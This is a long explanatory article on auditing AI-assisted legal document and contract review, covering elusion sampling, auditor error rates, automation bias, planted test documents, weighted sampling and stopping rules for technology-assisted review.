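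The blind figures also warrant caution. The table of results gives no confidence intervals, and the paper's formula adds up the relevant documents in each sample with no mention of weighting each sample by the size of its pile. The authors say they followed *Broiler Chicken*, so they probably did use weights. If they didn't, the estimates could be badly wrong, because the sample sizes were not in proportion to the piles. The design called for 400 documents from each of ten piles, whatever their size, and 1,600 from the documents that neither tool had shown the barristers.

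The lawsuit settled before the team had finished, so four topics have no recall estimate from the blind sample, and the review of topic 3 with the provider's tool ended early. The settlement's confidentiality clause also prevents the researchers from releasing the documents, so outsiders can check the team's calculations but not how it judged the documents.

### What has changed since 2024

The comparison between the two tools is out of date. When the barristers used the provider's tool, it filled 30% of the review queue with mid-ranking and randomly chosen documents, which slowed down the search for relevant ones. Users can now turn this off, according to the paper. There are also now generative tools that can make decisions the 2024 tools left to people.

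The comparison between the two checks is less dated. Two years later, the Redgrave study found the same weakness in elusion sampling, using newer software and a different kind of case.

O'Halloran and colleagues show that it is a mistake to calculate recall from the unread documents alone after people have rejected many of the documents they read. They want lawyers to stop using elusion tests altogether, but their results don't justify that, because an elusion test can still give a fair estimate of the relevant documents left in the unread pile.

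### Who had an interest in the results

Both studies come from people with something to gain. Grossman and Cormack developed the tool that won the 2024 comparison, with higher recall than the provider's tool on all six topics. Grossman had also drafted the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, the basis for the preferred check. The researchers wrote that they wanted to convince the court that their tool would not produce a worse result than the provider's, which the other side in the lawsuit was using. They therefore had a direct interest in finding fault with the provider's tool and method of checking.

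Relativity sells both tools in the Redgrave study, so a competitor could not have won, but it has a newer product to promote, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* leads with the 98% reduction in review hours. Keeling's account appeared on Relativity's blog. eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* repeated the study's findings with little criticism, and disclosed that Relativity sponsors the site. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant but uses its account of the study to advertise its own AI-enabled reviews. However, its own reviewers produced the 64%, a number that a review company would not choose to publicise.

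The study team's article is titled *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. Cameron thinks "better at TAR" would be more accurate, because the study compared one generative tool with one active-learning review on a yes-or-no question. "Nearly expert" is also generous, because only one expert marked the tool's work, and he later changed some of his own answers.

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate proof-of-concept study, but it is not an independent test because two of its authors also worked on the Redgrave paper. The Mallinckrodt documents are public, so researchers with no connection to Relativity could settle some of these questions. They could give the same 1,000 documents to two more experts who had not seen aiR's reasons, and count how many of the ten changed answers the experts agreed with.

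## What experiments show about auditors looking for rare documents

Every estimate so far depends on a lawyer reading the sample correctly, which is difficult when 99 of every 100 documents are irrelevant. Experiments with law students, online workers and people searching images show some of the ways an auditor can go wrong, but hardly any tested lawyers looking for documents that an AI had missed.

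### What blind review removes

An auditor who knows that the AI cleared a document may defer to that decision. If an email is ambiguous and the AI's note calls it routine scheduling, the easiest thing is to agree. Hiding the AI's labels, scores and notes removes this pressure.

Auditors may also skim cleared documents because they know that few are responsive, even if they distrust the AI. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this if every document in the stack comes from the cleared pile, so the team has to mix in documents that the AI didn't clear.

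### Reading with the AI's answer in view

Automation bias, the undue trust in software that Cameron warned about in the Redgrave study, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The closest legal test is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt-collection cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the file met seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. The assistant gave an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence for it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and about 26% faster.

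Blind review may still suit audits despite this result, because an audit looks for documents the AI wrongly cleared, so what matters is how readers do when the AI is wrong. In those cases the advantage reversed. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but students without it tended to get slightly more of the same questions right. The difference was only a few cases per requirement. A legal team could reasonably show AI recommendations to its reviewers and still hide them from its auditor.

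Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked suggested carbon-dioxide figures against tables in company reports. Those who had to correct each error they found accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect.

The finding about corrections affects how an audit form should be designed. If "not responsive" takes one click, but "responsive" also requires choosing an issue and writing an explanation, auditors save work by missing responsive documents. They should record a yes or no first and add the details later.

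It's less clear how strongly this applies to experienced lawyers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced litigator may therefore defer to the AI less than these experiments suggest. But hiding the labels takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to risk showing them.

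### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to decide that an image contained no tool. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the same percentages and lists replications with letter searches, driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions, but none that involved reading documents.

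The effect may be worse for rare kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap could come from differences between the items. If the effect carries over to documents, an auditor would be most likely to overlook a wrongly cleared document that doesn't belong to any familiar group.

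There are several explanations for why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they say one is there, but they aren't reliably worse at telling targets from everything else. Searchers may also give up sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. Some misses are hasty answers, which people can correct if the experiment lets them, as *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed.

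### Does the effect carry over to documents?

The tendency to miss rare items probably applies in part to document audits. Finding one relevant paragraph in a 60-page report is a search, and an auditor who expects nothing may stop at page ten. But deciding whether a borderline email falls within a request is closer to categorization, where rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received no feedback began to count more things as belonging to a category as examples of it became rarer. An auditor who has read 200 irrelevant emails in a row might likewise start to judge unresponsive emails to be responsive.

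People's bias towards saying "nothing here" was larger in experiments where they were told after every answer whether they were right. Auditors don't get that feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem. The published studies may also exaggerate it, because the smaller ones tended to report the largest effects.

The default-judgment experiment is a useful comparison because the students in it were reading legal files. Only 11 of the 204 case reviews done without AI involved a defect serious enough to rule out judgment. The students caught eight of the 11, so they missed 27%, close to the 30% in the tool experiment. But they also wrongly rejected 18% of the sound cases, so they were not reluctant to find fault. Worledge and colleagues didn't vary how common the defects were, so the 27% can't be attributed to rarity.

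The court that had handled these cases did much worse. The researchers found defects of this kind in six of 92 randomly sampled requests for judgment, and the court had granted all 92. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, whereas the students had more time and a checklist of requirements. A checklist and extra time probably help an auditor at least as much as any technique from laboratory studies of search.

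### Are disagreements between lawyers errors?

It only makes sense to talk about an auditor's mistakes if responsiveness is more than a matter of opinion. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) gives figures from two earlier studies in which separate teams reviewed the same documents. Any two teams agreed on 66% to 85% of the documents in one study and 70% to 76% in the other.

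Grossman and Cormack used a 2009 mock review to find out why lawyers disagree. The review was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Law students and contract lawyers marked about 49,000 documents as responsive or non-responsive to seven made-up requests. Teams testing search methods could appeal any decision, and a senior lawyer for each request ruled on the appeals. The senior lawyers overturned 28.8% of the responsive decisions and 2.6% of the non-responsive ones.

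Grossman and Cormack then reread a sample of the overturned decisions, expecting most of the documents to be borderline. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of cases, clearly wrong in about 5%, and arguably right or wrong in only about 5%. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, includes an email whose author wrote "I'll be shredding". A contract lawyer had coded it as not responsive to a request about destroying documents.

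The senior lawyers weren't perfectly consistent either. Grossman had been the authority on the shredding request, and Cormack questioned ten of her rulings. When she recoded those documents blind and in random order, she repeated five of her decisions, reversed three and called two arguable. These were the ten most doubtful documents in the sample, so they are a poor measure of her overall consistency.

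The study is good evidence that careless error was common in this review. It's weaker evidence about discovery in general, because it covered only decisions that somebody had successfully appealed, and both researchers had taken part in the exercise. Fantasy football, the subject of one request, is also easier to recognise than reckless disregard of federal rules, the test in the opioid study. The researchers were more willing to accept disagreement as reasonable when they wrote about the opioid documents in 2026.

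Rereading a document can correct an error but cannot settle a real ambiguity, so somebody has to set a rule for borderline documents, preferably before the audit. The auditor should also be able to mark documents as "arguable", so that the team can report elusion both with and without those documents counted as misses.

The TREC figures also show how much reviewers' accuracy can vary between requests. The percentages below are calculated from the appeal counts, assuming that every decision that wasn't overturned was right.

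| Request | Share of coded documents that were responsive | Responsive documents the first reviewers caught | Irrelevant documents they wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 5.5% | 70% | 6.2% |
| Accounting standard FAS 140 | 29% | 78% | 2.3% |
| Financial forecasts | 4.6% | 25% | 1.3% |
| Destroying documents | 3.1% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Energy schedules | 13.5% | 94% | 17% |
| Contacts with analysts | 2.6% | 100% | 0.7% |
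| Fantasy football | 12.5% | 88% | 0.3% |
| All seven | 10% | 78% | 3.7% |

The reviewers did worst on two of the requests with the fewest responsive documents, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. The request about analysts doesn't fit this pattern, but nobody appealed any "non-responsive" decisions on it, so any misses there would not show up. Seven requests that differ in many ways can't establish whether the rarity of responsive documents explains the reviewers' poor performance. The exercise also deliberately included many contested documents, and Grossman and Cormack warn against using it to estimate reviewers' general error rates. But the exercise does suggest that a team shouldn't use an error rate from another case.

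### What an auditor's mistakes do to the result

Take the running example, with 90,000 cleared documents and a true elusion rate of 1%. Suppose the auditor catches 80% of the misses and wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant documents as responsive. The reported rate is then:

(80% × 1%) + (1% × 99%) = 0.80% + 0.99% = 1.79%

A sample of 2,401 documents would contain about 24 real misses. The auditor would find 19 of them and add 24 false alarms, for a total of 43. The team would report recall of 71% instead of 82%. If it had agreed to a 75% recall target, which allows 35 misses in a sample this size, a sound review would fail because of the auditor's errors.

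The next table keeps true elusion at 1% and changes only the auditor.

| Misses caught | Irrelevant documents wrongly marked | Reported elusion | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00% | 82% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.80% | 85% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.50% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1.00% | 82% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.79% | 71% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.49% | 75% |

In the fourth row, the two kinds of error cancel out. Oard and Webber warn against relying on this, because the balance depends on how common responsive documents are. If true elusion were 3%, the same auditor would report 2.6%. In the last two rows, an auditor who overlooks half the misses gives a more accurate estimate than one who overlooks a fifth, because the first auditor counts fewer real misses on top of the false alarms.

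### The correction formula

If the team knows both of the auditor's error rates, it can work backwards:

True elusion = (reported elusion − wrong-mark rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-mark rate)

In the example, that is (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 1%. (Oard and Webber give an equivalent formula for the bias, but their labels for the true and measured rates are the wrong way round.)

The team also has to estimate the auditor's error rates. Suppose it tests the auditor on 300 documents known to be irrelevant, and the auditor wrongly marks three. The true wrong-mark rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Corrected elusion is 2% at the lower rate but negative, which is impossible, at the higher one. Measuring a 1% wrong-mark rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 4,200 documents, more than are in the audit itself.

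Uncertainty about the catch rate affects the corrected elusion estimate much less. If the auditor catches 40 of 50 known responsive documents, the true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The corrected estimate then ranges only from 0.9% to 1.2%, ignoring ordinary sampling error.

It's better to remove the false alarms than to estimate how many there are. A second lawyer can reread the 43 marked documents in about an hour. If that lawyer correctly throws out the 24 false alarms, 19 misses remain, or 0.8%. Dividing by the auditor's 80% catch rate raises the estimated miss rate to 1%. Without that division, the review would look better than it was, because the second reading removes false alarms but doesn't recover the misses the auditor overlooked.

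This still relies on the second lawyer being right. Oard and Webber point out that when TREC tried a correction of this kind in 2010, the authority meant to supply the correct answers also made mistakes.

### Planting documents and mixing the piles

The team can't measure the auditor's catch rate by rechecking a few of the documents the auditor rejected. In the example, about five overlooked misses would be scattered among 2,358 rejected documents, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. The team can instead plant documents that it already knows are responsive and count how many the auditor finds. Airport security does something similar. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require software that projects fake threats into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who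 miss too many have to retrain.

The planted documents need to be about as hard to recognise as the real misses. Documents that the AI flagged most confidently will probably be easy for a lawyer to recognise too. Suppose the auditor catches 95% of the planted documents but only 60% of the real misses. With the false alarms removed, corrected elusion would be 0.6% ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63%, and the team would estimate 570 misses when there were 900. The team would do better to plant documents that the AI wrongly cleared in a pilot, or flagged documents close to the cut-off, once an expert has confirmed that they are responsive.

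Planting documents may also make the auditor more alert. Becker and colleagues had people look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the screens contained one. Adding 50 screens with known targets helped people find more of the real ones, apparently because targets then seemed more common. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind that the added screens showed more often. If every planted document is about pricing, an auditor may get better at spotting pricing emails and no better at anything else, so the team should spread the planted documents across the requests.

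Some evidence points the other way. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only one helped, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but even a small one would matter in an audit, where false alarms can easily outnumber real misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Planting documents therefore makes sense mainly as a way to measure the auditor's performance, and any improvement in alertness is a bonus.

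Mixing in flagged documents also makes responsive documents less rare. Adding 500 flagged documents and 50 planted ones to the 2,401 cleared ones would raise the share of responsive documents in the stack from 1% to about 9%, which is still low. Reaching even 20% with flagged documents alone would take about 2,300 and nearly double the reading. The 500 are still worth including, as in *Broiler Chicken*, to keep the review blind and to estimate precision.

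### What a second reader adds

Two auditors who each catch 80% of the misses would together catch 96% if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes will usually be related, because both auditors will tend to overlook the same obscure documents. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading in visual search as mixed. A full second reading would also take about another week, and someone would have to settle the disagreements.

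High agreement between the two readers proves very little when responsive documents are rare. Suppose each reader marks 20 of 2,000 documents as responsive, with ten marked by both. They agree on 99% of the documents, but on only a third of the 30 that either marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, would be about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Grossman and Cormack asked 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Two participants picked none, so they agreed on every letter, and both scored 64%. Similarly, if 1% of the documents in a cleared pile are relevant (1% elusion), two auditors who marked nothing would agree perfectly and be right 99% of the time, while missing every relevant document.

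When money is limited, the second lawyer should start with everything the first one marked. The second lawyer needs to be blind too, and should get the marked documents mixed with a similar number of unmarked ones. Otherwise, the second lawyer will defer to the first instead of to the AI. A full second reading is worth paying for when the first lawyer misses many of the planted documents.

### The procedure in order

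1. Write down what counts as responsive, including the rule for borderline documents, and fix the sample size.
2. Draw the random sample of cleared documents. Somebody other than the auditor adds a random sample of flagged documents and about 50 planted ones, and keeps the list of which is which.
3. Remove every AI label, score and rationale, all earlier coding, and any folder name or document number that gives away the pile. Then shuffle the stack.
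4. The auditor reads the original files, with a checklist and regular breaks, and marks each one "responsive", "not responsive" or "arguable". Each answer takes the same number of clicks. The auditor gets no feedback but can go back and change an answer.
5. Lock the answers and save a copy.
6. A second lawyer blindly rereads the cleared documents that the auditor marked "responsive" or "arguable", mixed with some that the auditor didn't mark. A third lawyer settles any disagreements.
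7. Open the list. Work out the auditor's catch rate from the planted documents, then leave those and the flagged documents out of the elusion count.
8. Report elusion as the auditor first coded it, after the second reading, and after dividing by the catch rate, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the catch rate as well as in the sample.
9. Only now show the auditor the AI's rationales, as Redgrave did before its expert changed ten answers, and record any changes separately.

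## Auditing contracts an AI agent cleared

Lawyers also use AI to search contracts for particular clauses. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers need to know which customers could end their contracts because of the sale (under a change-of-control clause) and where the target has accepted unlimited liability. An AI agent can read every agreement in the deal and list the clauses it finds. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) describes LEXI, a system for this work that leaves factual review, legal assessment and the final report to lawyers. But if an agent finds none of these clauses in a contract, it reports nothing, and the lawyers have no reason to open it.

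### How often models miss a clause that is there

Most of the evidence comes from one public dataset, *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It contains 510 commercial contracts in which trained law students marked the passages relevant to 41 types of clause. Three more annotators checked each label. The contracts come from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so they are more complicated than most contracts and contain more of the rare clauses.

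Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, tested 19 language models on the 102 contracts that CUAD sets aside for testing. Each model received a full contract and had to copy out the sentences that answered a question, or reply "no related clause". About 30% of the contract-and-question pairs had a relevant clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview wrongly replied that there was none 1.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.5%, and GPT 4.1 7.1%. The worst result was 30.6%, from a compressed version of the small open model Qwen3 8B. (These rates appear to be shares of the pairs that had a clause, because 30.6% of all pairs would be more than the number with anything to miss.)

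One small model, Gemma 3 4B, had a false-absence rate of zero. Its other scores imply that it avoided misses by returning text for nearly every question, including most of those that had no answer.

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models on all 510 contracts, three times each, asking all 41 questions in a single prompt. The last column below is the elusion rate, assuming 32% of the clauses were present, which is roughly what the published accuracy figures imply.

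| Model | Present clauses reported absent | Absent clauses reported present | "Absent" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | about 3% |
| qwen3-32b | 10.8% | 13.4% | about 6% |
| gpt-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | about 6% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 18.0% | 7.7% | about 8% |

Llama had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, but also the most misses, so a buyer who chose a tool by accuracy would have picked the worst one for clearing contracts. Two thirds of the questions had no clause to find, so a model that tends to answer "absent" gets most of them right. Llama missed 52.8% of clauses that involve numbers, such as liability caps and minimum purchase commitments.

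The software company Onit tested somewhat newer models. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 90% for GPT-5.4 and 86% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The remaining 10% to 14% includes wrong answers as well as false absences, so it is only an upper limit on the false-absence rate. The researchers used just 24 contracts, drawn from a pool in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items they wanted.

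These rates aren't a reliable guide to how AI will perform on a team's own contracts. Newer versions of the models may do better, and CUAD's contracts and answers have been public since 2021, so some models may have trained on them. The averages also hide poor results on the clauses that lawyers worry about most. Liu and colleagues found that GPT 4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on uncapped liability, although their scoring also counts an incomplete passage as a failure. Tekin (2026) reports in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* that only 13 of the 102 test contracts contain such a clause. If a model missed one of the 13, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 36%.

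### Counting contracts or counting answers

An agent answers a list of questions about each contract, so a team can count either wrong answers or contracts with at least one wrong answer. Suppose the agent answers ten questions about each of 600 contracts. It answers "absent" every time and is wrong 60 times, which is 1% of its 6,000 answers. The share of contracts with at least one wrong answer is 10% if the 60 errors are in 60 different contracts, but 1% if they are all in the same six. If an audit report gives an error rate of 1% without naming the unit, readers can't tell whether it refers to answers or contracts.

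It usually makes sense to sample contracts and check every "absent" answer in each one. A lawyer has to read most of a contract to confirm that one clause isn't there, and looking for nine others at the same time adds little work. But the sampling frame should include every contract with an "absent" answer to a question that matters. If it includes only contracts in which the agent found nothing at all, it leaves out any contract in which the agent found the exclusivity clause but missed the change-of-control clause.

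Sixty contracts with ten questions each give 600 checked answers, but these are weaker evidence than 600 answers from 600 contracts, because a badly scanned or oddly drafted contract tends to cause several errors. The usual adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per contract and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same contract. With ten answers per contract and a correlation of 0.2, the 600 answers are equivalent to about 214 independent ones. Tekin avoids guessing the correlation by redrawing whole contracts from the results 1,000 times, with repeats, and measuring how much the error rate varies. This doesn't work for a sample with no errors, since every redraw also has none.

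A "contract" should include its schedules and amendments. A two-page amendment may give a customer the right to terminate on a change of control, and an agent that reads only the main agreement will correctly report that the main agreement contains no such right.

The auditor needs the same written definitions as the agent, and they can be broader than a lawyer expects. CUAD's change-of-control question includes clauses that require consent or notice for an assignment "by operation of law", which may appear under the heading "Assignment". Its uncapped-liability question includes contracts that cap liability in general but not for one type of breach, such as infringing intellectual property, so an agent that stops reading at the cap will miss the exception.

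Finally, the agent should have to give an explicit answer to every question. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's experiment, qwen3-32b failed to return complete results for the same five contracts in all three runs. If a missing answer is recorded as "clause absent", a failed run looks the same as a finding of no risky clauses.

### Errors that come in groups

Contracts are especially prone to the repeated errors described in the first section because companies reuse their own templates. If 200 of the 600 contracts follow the target's standard reseller agreement and the agent misreads its change-of-control wording, that one error may cause 200 misses. A random sample of 60 would include about 20 of those contracts, but if a template were used in only 15 contracts, the sample would have about a 20% chance of including none of them.

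The audit takes less of a lawyer's time if the team deals with templates before drawing the sample. The team can group the contracts by template, have a lawyer read each template once, and use ordinary document-comparison software to find the contracts that depart from it. The lawyer would learn little more from reading identical wording twenty times, so negotiated contracts deserve more of the lawyer's time.

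Errors can also concentrate in contracts that don't share a template. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models tried to predict a clause that the researchers had hidden from each of 119 contracts. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors, and all six models got the same five contracts wrong. Predicting a hidden clause is a different task from finding a visible one, so this only weakly supports the earlier point that models tend to miss the same documents.

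*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking AI-written medical notes were much better at verifying what a note contained than at noticing what it left out. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers didn't fix this, but replacing the question about absence with a list of specific facts to look for helped. For contracts, that would mean asking a second model to quote every passage about mergers, share sales or assignment, and letting a lawyer decide whether any of them is a change-of-control clause. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's study, having several AI agents debate each finding cut invented clauses by 45% but lowered the false-absence rate only from 15.8% to 14.4%.

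### What 60 clean contracts out of 600 prove

Suppose an agent has cleared 600 contracts for change of control. A lawyer reads a random 60 of them, blind, and finds no misses. The rule of three puts the ceiling on the miss rate at 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, which is 30 contracts. That rule is meant for an endless pile. The lawyer has read a tenth of this one and can't draw the same contract twice, so an exact calculation gives a slightly lower figure.

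Imagine that the pile contains *K* bad contracts. The sample comes back clean only if all of them are among the 540 that the lawyer didn't read. The first bad contract has a 540 in 600 chance of being there. If it is, 539 unread places remain out of 599, so the second has a 539 in 599 chance, and so on:

Chance of a clean sample = (540 ÷ 600) × (539 ÷ 599) × … , with *K* fractions in all

For 27 bad contracts, the last fraction is 514 ÷ 574 and the product is 5.4%. For 28, the product is 4.9%. The lawyer can therefore rule out 28 or more bad contracts at 95% confidence, but not 27, which is 4.5% of the pile. The result doesn't depend on how the bad contracts are grouped, because every contract had the same chance of selection.

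Twenty-seven misses is an upper limit, but the benchmark results suggest that it's plausible. In the CUAD test set, 26 of the 102 contracts have a change-of-control clause. If the team's contracts had the clause at the same rate and the agent made errors at gpt-5.2's average rates, 600 cleared contracts would include about 26 misses, and a sample of 60 would still contain no misses about 6% of the time. Ordinary commercial contracts probably have fewer of these clauses, which would mean fewer misses.

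The next table shows how the ceiling falls if the lawyer reads more of the 600 and still finds nothing.

| Contracts read, all clean | Most bad contracts that 95% confidence can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 60 | 27 |
| 120 | 13 |
| 300 | 4 |
| 466 | 1 |
| 570 | 0 |

With only 600 contracts, the buyer may well care about the number of bad ones, not just the rate, and sampling is an expensive way to get that number close to zero.

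### Reading more of the contracts that matter

In one comparison, three of the four AI tools missed a standard most-favoured-nation clause that the human lawyer found. The comparison is described in Artificial Lawyer's *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review* (2025), by the head of a company that sells contract-review software. Such a clause promises a customer terms as good as any other customer gets. After an acquisition, according to the article, it could hold a much larger buyer to the old terms. Missing the clause in the target's biggest contract could change the price of the deal, while missing it in a small supply agreement might cost nothing.

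A simple random sample ignores this difference. Suppose 100 of the 600 contracts are high-value and the lawyer has time to read 100 in total. A simple random sample would include about 17 high-value contracts. If all 17 were clean, the lawyer could be 95% confident only that at most 14 of the 100 high-value contracts are bad. If the lawyer instead reads 50 high-value contracts and 50 of the other 500, and all 50 high-value contracts are clean, that limit falls to four.

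The team then has to weight the results, much as the *Broiler Chicken* protocol weights its piles. Each high-value contract had a one in two chance of selection, so each one the lawyer reads counts as two. The others had a one in ten chance, so each counts as ten. If the lawyer finds three misses among the high-value contracts and one among the rest, the estimate is 3 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 16 bad contracts, or 2.7% of the pile. Without weights, four misses in 100 sampled contracts would give an estimate of 24.

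The weights keep the estimate unbiased because they offset the uneven chances of selection. A bad low-value contract enters the sample one time in ten and then counts as ten, so it counts as one on average. A bad high-value contract enters half the time and counts as two, which also averages one. This works only if every contract has some chance of selection. If the team never samples small contracts, no weighting can account for the misses among them.

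The drawback is that the total is less stable, because one extra miss among the low-value contracts adds ten to it. The team should therefore also report the two groups separately. It should take contract values from the company's accounts rather than from the agent. Lincoln and colleagues found that every model they tested was poor at extracting annual contract value, with a best score of 0.476 out of 1.

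### When to read everything

If the buyer can't tolerate a single miss, reading all 600 contracts makes more sense than sampling. As the table shows, the lawyer would have to read 570 of them anyway to be 95% confident that none was bad.

Otherwise, whether to read every contract depends on what a miss would cost. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour and takes 15 minutes to check one contract for one clause. Checking all 600 contracts would take 150 hours and cost $75,000, or $125 each. If about 4.3% of the contracts are bad, as in the benchmark-based example, the buyer spends roughly $2,900 for each miss the lawyer finds. If only 0.5% are bad, the buyer spends $25,000 per miss. Reading everything is worthwhile when the average miss would cost more than that, as it might for a contract with a major customer but probably wouldn't for an office-cleaning agreement.

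A full check for all 41 types of clause costs far more. Hendrycks and colleagues allow five to ten minutes a page, and their contracts average about 18 pages. At that pace, 600 contracts would take 910 to 1,820 hours and cost $455,000 to $910,000. Few buyers who used an AI to save money would pay that to check its work.

Most teams would do better to read all the high-value contracts and a random sample of the rest. Checking the 100 high-value contracts for change of control would take 25 hours, and checking 60 of the other 500 would take another 15. From the sample, the team can judge whether the agent is missing enough among the smaller contracts to justify reading them all. A lawyer who read everything but caught only 80% of 26 bad contracts would still miss about five, so a second lawyer should read the few contracts on which the price of the deal depends.

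## Repeating the audit and acting on what it finds

A legal team that fails an audit will usually repair the review and audit it again. If the team keeps auditing until a sample passes, the review may pass by luck. Suppose a review isn't good enough but has a 20% chance of passing any single audit. Over five independent audits, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once, even if nobody improves it.

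Repeating an audit until it passes is more misleading when the samples are small. If only the sample's own rate is compared with the 3% limit in *James*, a review with a true elusion rate of 3.5% has about a 10% chance of passing with a sample of 2,401, and about a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries. With samples of 300, the chance over five tries is about 92%. The rate reported from a passing sample will also be too low, because it must be 3% or less.

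### Testing a review while it runs

In continuous active learning, the team has to decide after every batch whether to stop, which can mean hundreds of tests. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021; Lewis worked at Reveal-Brainspace, a review software company) describes the usual method. Before the review starts, lawyers code a random sample of the collection and hide their answers from the software. After each batch, the team calculates what share of the sample's responsive documents the review has reached. It stops the first time that share meets the recall target.

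Stopping as soon as the recall estimate meets the target makes the estimate too high. Lewis and colleagues work through a simple case with a target of 50% recall. If the sample contains ten responsive documents, the team stops on reaching the fifth, but the paper's formula gives an average recall of only about 45% at that point.

Other teams review until responsive documents become rare and then sample the unread pile. If they find too many misses, they add the sample to the training data, continue reviewing and draw another sample later. Each sample is new, but the review still stops at the first one with few enough misses, even if that result is due to chance.

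### Fixing the stopping point in advance

One way to avoid this bias is to use a random sample of responsive documents. If all the responsive documents were listed in the order the review would reach them, recall would reach 80% four fifths of the way down the list. Nobody knows when the review has reached that point, but the sample can show that it probably has.

Suppose the random sample contains 14 responsive documents and the team agrees to stop only when the review has reached all of them. The review will stop before 80% recall only if all 14 are among the first 80% of responsive documents in the review order. Each has an 80% chance of being there, so the chance for all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Once the review has found all 14, the team can therefore be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. Thirteen documents would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%, which is above the 5% allowed.

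The team can check its progress as often as it likes because it chose the stopping point before it started. If it had stopped at 12 of the 14 because 12 ÷ 14 is more than 80%, recall would have been below 80% about 45% of the time.

With a larger sample, the review can stop before it has reached every sampled document. For *r* responsive documents in the sample and a recall target *t*, the team stops at the *j*th, where *j* is the smallest number that satisfies:

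Σ (from *k* = *j* to *r*) C(*r*, *k*) × *t*ᵏ × (1 − *t*)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≤ 5%

The left side is the chance that *j* or more of the sampled documents are in the first part of the line, before recall reaches *t*. C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *r*. The table gives some of the stopping points Lewis and colleagues calculated for 80% recall. At the running example's richness of 4.9%, the second column shows roughly how many random documents a lawyer would need to read to find that many responsive ones.

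| Responsive documents in the sample | Random documents to read | Stop after reaching | Estimated recall at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 290 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 450 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 610 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 1,020 | 45 | 90% |
| 129 | 2,630 | 111 | 86% |
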